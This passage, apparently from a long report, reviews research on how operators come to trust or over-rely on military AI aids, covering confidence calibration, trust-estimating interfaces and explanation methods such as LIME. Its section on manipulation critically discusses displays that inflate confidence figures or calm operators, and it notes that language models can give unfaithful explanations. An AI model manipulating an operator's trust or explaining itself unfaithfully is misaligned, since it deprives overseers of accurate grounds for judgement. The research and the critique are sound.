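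A more serious omission for military use is that these measures don't cover cases where the system fails to raise an alert, because they apply only when there is advice for a person to accept or refuse. If a launcher crosses the analyst's screen and the software draws no box around it, the experiment records nothing. Testers can count the software's silence as the output "no launcher", as long as they know about every launcher in the footage. But to record the analyst's first answer as well, they would have to ask the analyst to search all the video unaided, which is the work the software was meant to take over.

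Asking people for their own answer before they see the system's advice may also change how they rely on it. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", in which the interface makes people think before they accept advice, among the methods that improved reliance. Committing to an answer first seems likely to have a similar effect, so these experiments may underestimate automation bias among operators who see the advice immediately.

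These experiments provide useful methods, but their error rates are a poor guide to what a trained crew will do. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and seven simulated the AI. Few examined how reliance develops over time, which matters for an analyst who will use the same software for months.

### Measurement in the armed forces

In 2023 the Pentagon's research and engineering office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop methods of their own. The Potomac Officers Club's *Department of Defense to Launch Pilot Center for Evaluating AI Trustworthiness* put the pilot's funding at about $20 million. The Pentagon official Kim Sablon said the centre would bring together the people who test equipment and those who research and develop it. According to Carnegie Mellon's own 2024 account,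 *SEI and DOD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, there were no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust.

CaTE has studied soldiers, who are rare in the academic experiments. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Short, Cady and colleagues, describes how an Army laboratory working on AI-enabled armaments collected trust measures from more than 80 soldiers. The soldiers took part in table-top exercises, simulations, mock battles between opposing forces and events where engineers were integrating the equipment. Mock battles have a practical advantage over real ones because the organisers know what was on the battlefield and where.

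In April 2025 Mellinger, Brooks and colleagues published the centre's guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons. Its recommendations and observations draw on emerging practices, metrics and tools, but weapons programmes are not required to follow them. It is unclear whether the centre is still operating in late 2026.

Measurement could continue after a system enters service. Christianson and colleagues propose monitoring the operators as well as the AI, much as air forces check an aircraft before and during flight and also keep evaluating its crew. But operational records seldom fill the whole two-by-two table. If the analyst rejects an alert and the truck drives away, nobody may ever learn whether it was a launcher, so the decision could belong under *b* or *d*. Alerts that lead to a strike are more likely to be reviewed, though the strike may destroy the evidence. Error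 rates calculated only from the cases a unit followed up could be misleading, so exercises with known targets are still necessary.

### Criticisms of the measures

One criticism is that researchers confuse trust with trustworthiness. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) separates a system's actual trustworthiness from how trustworthy a person perceives it to be, and both of these from the person's trust and behaviour. Questionnaires often blur these distinctions. *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care* used a "trust in automation" questionnaire whose three main dimensions all concern perceived trustworthiness. On a five-point scale, people rated the developers' intentions 4.40 and the system's performance 3.62.

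The criticism is fair, but how much it matters depends on how the ratings are used. If an army is comparing two displays, either kind of rating will show which one operators prefer. The confusion does more harm when officials treat a good rating, or heavy use, as proof that the system works. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that reviews of the field warn against using people's observed reliance on a system as a measure of its trustworthiness.

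Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, also criticise researchers for saying that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are distinct but measuring both in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow the AI. Two other papers from 2026 support this criticism. One of them, *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, draws the distinction carefully but does not measure the system's performance. It asks participants to judge for themselves whether their trust matches the system, so an overconfident person could score very well.

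Ding and colleagues built a chatbot that estimates the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness during a conversation, then subtracts one from the other to get a "trust gap". Whether the user accepts the outputs counts for about 85 per cent of the trust estimate, so the gap mostly measures reliance. After 144 recorded steps, they concluded that the comparison should use the underlying evidence instead of two single numbers. The worked example shows why, because subtracting the system's accuracy from each operator's acceptance rate gives zero for both operators.

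The distinction also affects which remedy an army chooses. If an analyst doubts a wrong label but passes it on to avoid another complaint from the commander, this will look like automation bias in a behavioural record. Engineers might then add a clearer warning about doubtful labels, even though the analyst already doubted this one. Researchers could detect the doubt by asking for a trust rating on each case before the decision, but the question might make the analyst more careful. *Questioning trust in AI research* (Schrills, Franke et al., 2026) investigated whether asking about trust changes how people depend on AI.

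Benk and Sokol object more broadly that calibration assumes someone knows the right answer. They imagine a hiker in fog whose software correctly identifies the shorter path. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from a storm, slips and is hurt. The software was right about the distance, but that does not show that following it was a good decision. Other researchers have tried to make calibration more rigorous by assigning a value to every outcome and calculating the best choice. Benk and Sokol reply that this works only when the decision problem is already settled.

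They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, such as whether a truck is a missile launcher. Software that recommends targets can combine that question in a single ranking with a less defined one, such as whether to strike the truck now, with a village nearby and a ceasefire under discussion. Testers have no correct answer to compare the operator's decision with on the second question, but they can still examine how operators reach it. For instance, they could plant a contradictory report among a recommendation's sources and record how many operators open it and what they do next.

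## Showing the operator how likely the system is to be right

An operator who follows right and wrong outputs at the same rate needs some way to tell them apart. The most direct form of transparency is a figure for how likely the system is to be right, and designers can display two. Reliability is the system's overall record, such as 80 per cent of trucks identified correctly in tests. Confidence is the system's estimate of how likely it is to be right about the case on the screen, perhaps 95 per cent for one truck and 55 per cent for the next. The labels are sometimes mixed up. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with West Point cadets, "high confidence" meant that the aid had been extensively tested.

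### From a score to a decision

An image classifier gives each truck a score between 0 and 1 for every label it has, but a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90 per cent chance of being right. Engineers call a system's confidence calibrated if the scores match the results, so that about 90 per cent of the trucks marked "launcher, 90 per cent" are launchers. This property of the software is separate from calibrated trust, which is a property of the operator. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a 90 per cent chance of rain on days when it rains only 70 per cent of the time. Modern neural networks are well known for this kind of overconfidence.

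Engineers correct the scores by running the software on cases where they know the answers. If 700 of the 1,000 trucks that scored 0.9 were launchers, the display should show 70 per cent for that score. Isotonic regression, the method that worked best for Nizri and colleagues, fits a curve through such results so that a higher score never gets a lower probability. On Australian weather records, it cut the average gap between the stated and actual frequencies from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8. The share of correct forecasts hardly changed, rising from 79.5 to 79.7 per cent.

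Calibrated figures can still be useless. If 80 per cent of the objects a detector labels as trucks are trucks, and it displays "80 per cent" on every one, the figures are perfectly calibrated, but the analyst can't use them to decide which labels to doubt. To be useful, the figures also have to be higher for correct outputs than for wrong ones.

The conversion from score to probability is valid only when the mix of cases matches the tests. Suppose half the test trucks were launchers, and 90 per cent of the trucks with a certain score were launchers. That score is then nine times as common among launchers as among other trucks. On a road where one truck in 100 is a launcher, the same score gives odds of 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, a probability of about 8 per cent. A display that still shows 90 per cent is badly wrong, even though the software recognises launchers as well as it did before.

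People may also misread an accurate figure. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Nizri and colleagues use its standard formula, in which *p* is the displayed probability and *w* is its weight in the person's decision:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ ÷ (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

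Earlier research found a γ of 0.71 for Americans. At that value, an operator would treat a displayed 90 per cent as about 79 per cent, and a displayed 10 per cent as about 17 per cent.

Nizri and colleagues tried to correct this distortion by shifting the display, for example showing 90 per cent when the calibrated probability was 80. They asked 150 people how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a forecast from one of five versions of the system. Calibration alone was not enough to bring people's decisions into line with the forecasts. Decisions correlated significantly more strongly with the forecasts when the system was both calibrated and shifted than in any other version, and an experiment on loan approvals had the same result. People's ratings of their trust did not differ between versions. These participants had no information about the weather besides the forecast,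 but an analyst can also see the truck, so a closer match with the system's probability is not necessarily a better decision.

Whether an operator should follow the system depends on the displayed figure, how likely the operator is to be right without help, and how serious a mistake would be. An analyst should usually follow a label shown as 75 per cent likely to be right if they would be right 60 per cent of the time alone, and ignore it if they would be right 85 per cent of the time. People often misjudge their own accuracy, and *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) found that those whose self-confidence did not match their correctness relied on AI wrongly more often, whether or not the AI's confidence was accurate. A figure of 70 per cent may be enough to send a drone for another look but far too low for a strike, because a mistaken strike would be much more serious.

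### Early experiments with pilots and combat identification

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested confidence displays on 30 instructor pilots. Each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network that helped detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, while the other fifteen saw continual updates of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to ice when that response was not working.

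This is good evidence that a changing figure can improve what experts do as well as what they believe. But the pilots could soon tell from the aircraft's behaviour whether they had responded correctly, an advantage the analyst lacks.

Canadian researchers studied a rifle-mounted device for telling friends from enemies. The device sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies (Bryant, 2009, *Combat Identification (15au)*). If no reply comes, the figure ahead may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is broken, so a soldier who assumes the figure is an enemy will sometimes shoot a friend.

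Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, whose study appeared in 2009, had 24 people use a simulated version of this device at different levels of reliability, and told half of them what the level was. To judge whether people relied on it appropriately, the researchers compared their readiness to fire with a calculated optimum. In the simplest case, a soldier should fire when

(chance of seeing this if it is an enemy) ÷ (chance of seeing this if it is a friend) > (share of friends ÷ share of enemies) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of missing an enemy)

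If four in five of the figures that do not reply are enemies and the two mistakes are equally bad, the right-hand side is 0.25, so weak visual evidence is enough to justify shooting. If shooting a friend is four times as bad as the other mistake, the right-hand side rises to 1, and the soldier should wait until the figure looks more like an enemy than a friend. If the system is less reliable, the soldier should wait for even stronger evidence.

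According to Bryant, people had difficulty estimating the device's reliability on their own, and telling them the true level led to appropriate trust and reliance. People who believed the device was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but the link between belief and reliance was weak. This fits Lee and See's chain, in which belief influences trust and trust influences reliance. In a second experiment, changes to how the device was switched on and how it gave its answer affected trust but generally not reliance.

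Neyedli and colleagues, who published their full results in 2011, studied how to display a system's reliability. According to Bryant's summary of the early results, people told friends from enemies better when a graphic broke up and dimmed as reliability fell. They also relied on the system more appropriately when one element of the display showed both the identification and its reliability than when separate elements did. A soldier watching a possible target may not look at a separate reliability gauge.

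A later experiment with soldiers was less encouraging. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, recruited 36 active-duty soldiers and analysed results from 29. In virtual reality, a figure walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, and the soldier had to decide from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. The soldier also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian. The figure had a box around it, and sometimes a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed the estimated probability that it was an enemy, updated ten times a second.

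There was little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate, but the displays did seem to remove soldiers' useful caution about calling anyone an enemy. With only the box, soldiers who called a distant figure in unmixed camouflage an enemy were wrong about 18 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent when they called one a friend. With the dots, the rates were 33 and 37 per cent. The margins of error are wide, and a programming fault delayed responses to distant figures by about a second. Still, the result is worrying because the simulated estimate was least accurate for distant figures, when soldiers seem to have relied on it most.

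### What a wrong figure costs

Suppose an analyst identifies 80 per cent of trucks correctly without help. The software displays a 90 per cent chance of being right for every truck, but it is right about only 70 per cent of them. The analyst reasonably defers to it because 90 is more than 80, and the analyst's accuracy falls to 70 per cent. If the software had displayed 70 per cent, the analyst would not have deferred to it.

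Accurate figures for each case could even produce a gain. Suppose the software is right about 95 of 100 trucks in the open but only 45 of 100 under trees, while the analyst gets 80 right in both places:

| Correct identifications | In the open (100) | Under trees (100) | Total (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 95 | 45 | 140 (70%) |
| Analyst alone | 80 | 80 | 160 (80%) |
| Analyst defers to a constant "90 per cent" | 95 | 45 | 140 (70%) |
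| Analyst has accurate figures for each place | 95 | 80 | 175 (87.5%) |

The gain depends on the analyst doing well where the software does poorly. If the trees also hide the truck from the analyst, and the analyst gets 95 right in the open and 65 under trees, accurate figures leave the total at 160. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which information about the AI's confidence did not improve people's decisions, because they also struggled with the cases where its confidence was low.

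Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of inaccurate confidence figures. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, first alone and then with a suggestion from an AI. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time for everyone, but its average displayed confidence was 60, 70 or 80 per cent, depending on the group. People who saw the 80 per cent figure followed wrong advice 41 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for those who saw the accurate figure. The advice raised accuracy by 7 percentage points in the overconfident group and 12 in the accurate one. Only 26 per cent of the people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Understated confidence was similarly harmful because it led people to reject good advice.

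In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI's confidence was too high or too low, and gave them feedback on its answers. This time 74 per cent of those with the overconfident AI recognised the problem. They followed less of its wrong advice, but they also distrusted it more and rejected more of its good advice, so their results did not significantly improve. An army that finds its software overconfident would therefore do better to correct its confidence figures than to warn operators about them.

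### What later experiments found

Recent studies disagree about whether confidence figures make people more selective or only more cautious. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying the AI's confidence significantly improved reliance, helping people follow it when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. In *Are You Really Sure?*, people who saw the AI's confidence followed less wrong advice but also rejected more right advice. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports research in which verbal hedging made people less likely to accept answers but no more accurate.

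One possible reason is that people pay more attention to a system's record than to its stated confidence. Nizri and colleagues cite a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which stated confidence had little influence on trust, and the accuracy people had been told about or seen mattered more. An analyst who has watched the software mistake three tanker trucks for launchers may discount a stated confidence of 95 per cent on the next truck, even if the figure is accurate.

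Some people may ignore the figures altogether. Research published by the Australian Army Research Centre put people in realistic simulations where they had to decide whether to shoot. It suggested that people may not always consider the information an AI gives them, although most researchers in the field assume they do. People can be much better at judging when to rely on AI if they have time and little is at stake. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI, participants missed chances to benefit from the AI 3.9 per cent of the time, and it misled them on 1.7 per cent of opportunities.

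A system can also use its confidence to decide who handles a case, so that the operator does not have to interpret that confidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the AI kept the cases where its confidence was high and passed the rest to people. Together they were 89.3 per cent accurate, compared with 87.7 per cent for the AI alone. Accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent when the people also saw evidence the AI had gathered, without its reasoning or its verdict. An army could sort drone footage this way. For strikes, the method would remove human review from the cases where the software was confident, including those it got wrong.

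### Why confidence fails in war

Confidence figures are based on past cases, and war keeps producing new kinds of case. Ordinary classifiers operate as if their training data contained every kind of object they will encounter. A classifier whose only labels are "launcher", "tanker" and "crane" has to label a combine harvester as one of the three, and often does so with high confidence. The US Air Force Research Laboratory has studied models that give unfamiliar objects low confidence instead. *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the laboratory's experiments, in which 130 people checked a model that sorted pictures of cats and dogs. They had 18 seconds for each set of 15 pictures, and a yellow border marked the five that the model had got wrong.

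Half the participants saw the model misclassify cats and dogs, while the others saw it misclassify animals such as squirrels, which it had never learned to classify. The second group said they understood better how the model worked, and they responded faster, but they corrected fewer errors. The task was easier than it would be in service, because the yellow border marked every error and nothing else. A real system would fail to flag some unfamiliar objects and would wrongly flag some familiar ones, such as ordinary trucks.

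Deception is harder to deal with because the enemy chooses what the software is shown. Suppose the software marks 100 trucks as 90 per cent likely to be launchers, and 90 of them are. The enemy then puts out 60 decoys good enough to get the same score. Now only 90 of 160 are launchers, or 56 per cent, but the display still shows 90 per cent. Better decoys would get even higher scores. Bryant describes the same difficulty for soldiers on foot, whose enemies carry varied equipment and try to blend in with civilians.

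The figure can also mislead when the image is old, because the truck may have moved since the satellite took it. If the software gave a 95 per cent chance that a launcher was at a site, and half of all launchers leave a site within six hours, the chance that it is still there six hours later is about 48 per cent. Engineers could show the age of the image beside the figure, or make the figure fall as the image gets older. The second option requires an estimate of how often launchers move, and the enemy can change how often it moves them.

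Language models add a further problem, because a single answer may contain a dozen claims. Engineers can estimate a model's uncertainty by looking at the probabilities it assigns to its words, asking it to give its confidence as a number, or comparing its answers when the same question is repeated. None of these methods directly measures whether an answer is true. A model may assign a high probability to the words "northern depot" because they fit the sentence, and state them firmly regardless of what is at the depot.

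*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of showing people how uncertain a language model is. In the study, 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of a model whose answers were wrong half the time. One group saw an uncertainty figure for the whole answer, another saw a figure for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw shading on individual words. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, which may be partly because the questions were so hard. Shading the words made people agree with the model more often. Figures for each step made people less likely to search the web or open the links provided, so the display partly replaced the checking it was meant to encourage. The study deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty estimates, because current models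 often remain overconfident when they are wrong. An intelligence officer reading a report drafted by a model would also see detailed uncertainty figures alongside errors that those figures may not reveal.

### Systems that estimate the operator's trust

Some researchers want software to estimate how much the operator trusts it and to intervene only when that trust seems too high or too low. Okamura and Yamada write in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* that most studies had examined continuous displays of information, and few had examined how to detect and correct poor calibration. They proposed inferring over-trust and under-trust from the person's behaviour and then showing a cue. In a test they published in 2020, people who received any kind of cue calibrated their trust better than those who received none.

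A simple way to estimate trust is to count the successes and failures the operator has seen. The estimate takes the form of a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Its average is α ÷ (α + β), and it gets narrower as the numbers grow. In a version for the analyst's software, the steps could be:

1. Start from what the analyst has been told. A briefing that the software is right 80 per cent of the time might give α = 8 and β = 2.
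2. Add 1 to α each time the analyst sees the software get a truck right.
3. Add 2 to β each time the analyst sees it get one wrong, on the assumption that failures affect trust more than successes.
4. Calculate the estimated trust, α ÷ (α + β), and subtract the software's tested reliability in the present conditions.
5. Display a warning if the difference is above 0.15. If it is below −0.15, remind the analyst how well the software performs in these conditions.

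Suppose the analyst sees 20 labels at noon, of which 18 are right. α is then 26 and β is 6, so the estimated trust is 0.81. The software's tested reliability at noon is 0.90, and the difference of −0.09 is too small to trigger a message. At dusk, its tested reliability falls to 0.60. The difference rises to 0.21, and a warning appears that the software is right about only six trucks in ten in this light. The analyst then sees five more labels, two of them wrong. The estimate falls to 29 ÷ 39, or 0.74, and the warning disappears because the difference is now just under the 0.15 threshold. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore deciding how much over-trust to tolerate in exchange for fewer interruptions.

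The calculation is easy, but its inputs may not be available. Somebody has to enter which labels were right, and at the front this is often unknown. The model also produces the same trust estimate for any two analysts who have seen the same results, unless engineers fit the weights to each person's ratings or behaviour. It also needs an accurate figure for the software's reliability in present conditions. The software could simply display that figure, so the trust estimate only helps decide when to interrupt the analyst. If decoys make the figure wrong, the warning will stay off when the analyst most needs it.

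Ding and colleagues built a more elaborate version into their chatbot. They estimated the user's trust with subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. When the gap between that estimate and the system's estimated trustworthiness passed a threshold, the chatbot displayed a warning and instructed the language model to change what it did next. The design called for an explanation when the user trusted the system too much, but in all six such cases observed, it was correcting the output that narrowed the gap. The thresholds were also supposed to make the chatbot react faster when more was at stake, but they did not. An observer entered the evidence about the system by hand, so the test did not show that software could gather it during an operation.

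An alternative is to adjust how much the system may do. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, modelled an operator and an AI that together weighed the likely civilian harm from a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city. In their model, the AI's authority grows with the operator's trust and with how far the two share an understanding of the situation, and shrinks as the environment becomes more uncertain. When they ran it, authority rose cautiously for about 30 minutes. Trust then collapsed too fast for the controls to reduce that authority gradually, so the AI lost it abruptly. No real operators took part, and the result depends on the values the modellers chose. But it raises the practical problem that an operator could suddenly get back a task they had stopped following closely.

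### Whether this manipulates the operator

Adjusting a display to change someone's trust can be criticised as manipulation. The shifted probabilities of Nizri and colleagues are a clear example, since the operator reads 90 per cent when the best estimate is 80. But Nizri and colleagues cite research by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was. If people tend to undervalue good advice, an exaggerated figure may bring them closer to the right decision.

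That defence fails when the operator is better than the software, as in the example of the analyst who loses ten points. It also depends on the figure staying with the person it was adjusted for. An analyst who reads "90 per cent" will probably pass it on, and a commander may then weigh it against unadjusted figures from other sources. If the commander's own display adjusts it again, the figure will move further from the original estimate.

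Some proposals go further and monitor the operator's body. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) describes a concept for a system that would infer trust from brain activity, heart signals and eye movements and adapt its explanations accordingly. Operators under high stress would get "proactive, calming explanations". When the AI was performing badly, the system could offer "reassuring explanations to recover trust". Yet an operator who is alarmed because the software keeps making mistakes has judged it correctly, and calming them would make their trust less accurate.

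Defenders of adaptive displays can argue that every display influences its user, and that a fixed one may mislead a tired operator more than an adaptive one. This reasonably supports changing timing or emphasis, such as enlarging an accurate warning at dusk, but not changing the displayed likelihood that the system is right or soothing an operator whose doubts are sound. Operators could also be told the rule that triggers each message, so they could object if it seemed designed to speed up approvals.

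Operators who knew the rule would still face some pressure, because the software would also record how much each of them appeared to trust it. If commanders could see that record, an analyst might accept doubtful labels to avoid looking uncooperative.

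## Explaining why the system reached its output

If the software shows a figure of 70 per cent beside the label "launcher", the analyst can learn how often such labels are right, but not whether this one is. An explanation might help the analyst check. If the software also shows that the label depended on a long tube on the truck's roof, the analyst can zoom in and see that the tube is a drainpipe. An explanation can therefore provide a reason to reject a particular output, which a confidence figure cannot. Experiments show that people sometimes use explanations this way, but sometimes take them as a reason to agree with the system.

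### What an explanation can contain

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014, sorts the contents of an explanation into three levels. An agent here means software that pursues a goal with some independence, such as a program that plans routes for drones. The levels follow an older account in which pilots and other operators need to perceive what is around them, understand it and foresee what will happen next.

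- Level 1 covers the agent's goals and current action: "Send the drone to search the northern road."
- Level 2 covers its reasons, including the constraints it took into account: "The drone is the fastest vehicle available, and the ground robot cannot cross the river."
- Level 3 covers the predicted outcome and its uncertainty: "The drone should arrive in 12 minutes, but fog may slow it."

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model on people directing several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a fallback. Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, made the recommended plan wrong.

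*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science organisation, gives the rates at which participants correctly accepted and correctly rejected the recommendation. The last column below combines these rates for a set of eight missions. Someone who always accepted the recommended plan would get five of the eight right.

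| Display | Correct use | Correct rejection | Right decisions in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

Showing the reasons helped with both kinds of decision, while showing the uncertainty helped mainly with rejection. The rate of automation bias fell from 45 per cent when participants saw only the plan to 19 per cent when they saw the full display. Participants did not take longer to respond, and their workload did not rise.

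This is strong support for explanations, but the conditions favoured them. The information behind each recommendation was accurate even when the recommendation was wrong, and the agent made mistakes because it lacked facts that the participant could find. If an agent lists speed, coverage and fog as its reasons, a person who has just read an order to keep boats out of the harbour can see that the order is missing. A list of factors may not reveal a different kind of error, such as an image classifier mistaking a drainpipe for a launch tube.

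Other experiments found drawbacks that Mercado and colleagues did not. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a replication by Stowers and colleagues in which people again made the best decisions with the fullest display, but took significantly longer to make them. It also describes a 2014 study by Helldin and colleagues in which people classified targets with an automated aid. Information about the sensors' accuracy and uncertainty helped them classify targets better but slowed them down and increased their workload.

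More detail can also undo the benefit. In another experiment in the article, participants guided a convoy while an agent recommended route changes. They accepted fewer bad recommendations when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. When it added that the fog report was an hour old, they were as complacent as people given no reason. Participants may not have known how to interpret the report's age. They also reported more trust in the agent with the two displays that led to worse decisions, so an army that chose the display operators trusted most would have picked a bad one.

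How much a system should explain may depend on the operator and the situation. Fernando and colleagues cite research in which adjusting the detail of explanations helped novices under heavy load but could frustrate experts. Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely result, without the reasons. Bhaskara noted that nobody had tested this suggestion as of 2017.

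*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) gives more reason for caution. In this experiment, 131 students each made 200 choices between two unmanned vehicles. They had up to 25 seconds per choice and the help of a recommender that was right 75 per cent of the time. The fuller display showed the recommender's calculation, including its mistakes. For example, if the recommender had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from the graph. Students with this display accepted more right recommendations, decided faster and reported less workload. But they were no better at rejecting wrong recommendations, even though the evidence of each error was on the screen.

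This result may differ from Mercado and colleagues' because of the work needed to find an error. Participants had to compare the graph with the map and the alerts, symbol by symbol, and a tidy graph may have convinced them that someone had already done this. They were also novices, whereas studies of trained people in more realistic tasks, including ships' navigators, nuclear plant operators and soldiers, have generally found that transparency improves performance, according to the article.

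### How software explains an image label

In these experiments, researchers could display the agent's reasons because they had designed the agent. An image classifier offers no such list. It turns the brightness of each pixel into a score through millions of multiplications and additions, and no single step corresponds to "has a launch tube". Engineers therefore often run a second program that constructs an explanation afterwards. One popular method, LIME, works on a picture of a truck as follows:

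1. Divide the picture into patches, such as the cab, the roof and the road behind.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score for "launcher".
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the score from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies that closely resemble the original.
5. Colour the patches that raise the score most.

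The formula in step 4 has the form

score ≈ *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + …

where each *z* is 1 if a patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and each *w* is the patch's estimated contribution. The analyst sees only the coloured patches.

The formula approximates the classifier, and the approximation can be wrong in ways that matter. Suppose the score is 0.9 whenever either the tube on the roof or the deep tyre tracks behind the truck are visible, and 0.1 when both are hidden. Fitted to the four possible combinations with equal weight, the formula is

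score ≈ 0.3 + 0.4 × tube + 0.4 × tracks

According to this formula, hiding the tube should lower the score by 0.4, but the score stays at 0.9 because the tracks alone are enough to produce it. An analyst who sees the tube highlighted may reasonably conclude that the software recognises launch tubes, even though it would give the same score to any heavy lorry on soft ground.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. An explanation can be persuasive without being faithful, because people judge it by whether it makes sense to them. An analyst who already believes that launchers have tubes may accept an explanation that cites the tubes, even if something else produced the output. The problem is greater with language models, which can write a fluent justification for almost any answer, with no guarantee that it matches the computation behind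 the answer. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, compare such explanations to telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents, a satisfying story that accounts for what the child can see but is false.

Engineers can check faithfulness to some extent by hiding the coloured patches and measuring how far the score falls. In the example, this would expose the mistake if they hid the tube alone, but not if they hid the tube and the tracks together. A good test result may also not last. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) warn in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* that explanations of object detection depend heavily on the model, its training data and the setting, and often get worse when conditions change. In medicine, the review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* concludes that persuasive but vague heat maps can hide a model's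 failures and make doctors overconfident.

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if it points to something the operator can judge independently. The coloured tube draws the analyst's eye to the roof, and if the analyst sees a drainpipe there, that is a good reason to doubt the label, whatever the classifier was responding to. This fails when the truck is a few blurred pixels, or when a recommendation combines phone records and radar tracks that the operator cannot interpret. The operator then has little besides the explanation to go on, so its faithfulness matters most in these cases.

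### What explanations do to reliance

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) reports an early large test of whether explanations improve decisions or only increase agreement with the AI. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with about 100 people in each version of each task. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Everyone helped by the AI saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this could be the words that LIME identified as influential.

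On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent. Adding the highlighted words made no significant difference on average, at 88 per cent, but an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The same two effects appeared with the admission questions.

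Bansal and colleagues found no program that could write reasonable explanations for the admission questions, so they based theirs on a textbook and also wrote a supporting argument for every wrong option. These arguments could not describe how the AI had reached its answer, yet they still persuaded people to accept it. The researchers also tried arguing for the AI's two leading answers when its confidence was low. This made people less likely to follow the AI in those cases, but it did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

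A small average gain can therefore hide a serious loss. If the AI is right a share *p* of the time, and explanations raise correct use by *g* percentage points while lowering correct rejection by *l*, overall accuracy changes by

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

If software is right 90 per cent of the time, and explanations raise operators' accuracy by 2 points when it is right but lower it by 10 when it is wrong, overall accuracy improves by 0.8 points (1.8 − 1.0). But operators also follow more of the wrong outputs, and in an army that can lead to strikes on fuel tankers.

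According to recent reviews, explanations have modest benefits. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. This correlation does not show whether the systems deserved that trust. Haag (2025), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, found that people did better on classification tasks with explainable AI than without AI, but that the explanations were not the main cause of the improvement. The size of the effect varied with the studies' risk of bias.

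Medical studies report better results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found that explanations increased doctors' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, and that diagnosis improved in 23 of 34 studies. But in some of these studies doctors received the AI's diagnosis and its explanation together, so the explanation may not have caused the improvement. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effects of the two in an experiment with difficult puzzles. People solved 24.6 per cent of them alone and between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent with the AI's answer, depending on what accompanied it. The experiment found no statistical evidence that explanations, heat maps or probabilities helped more than the answer alone.

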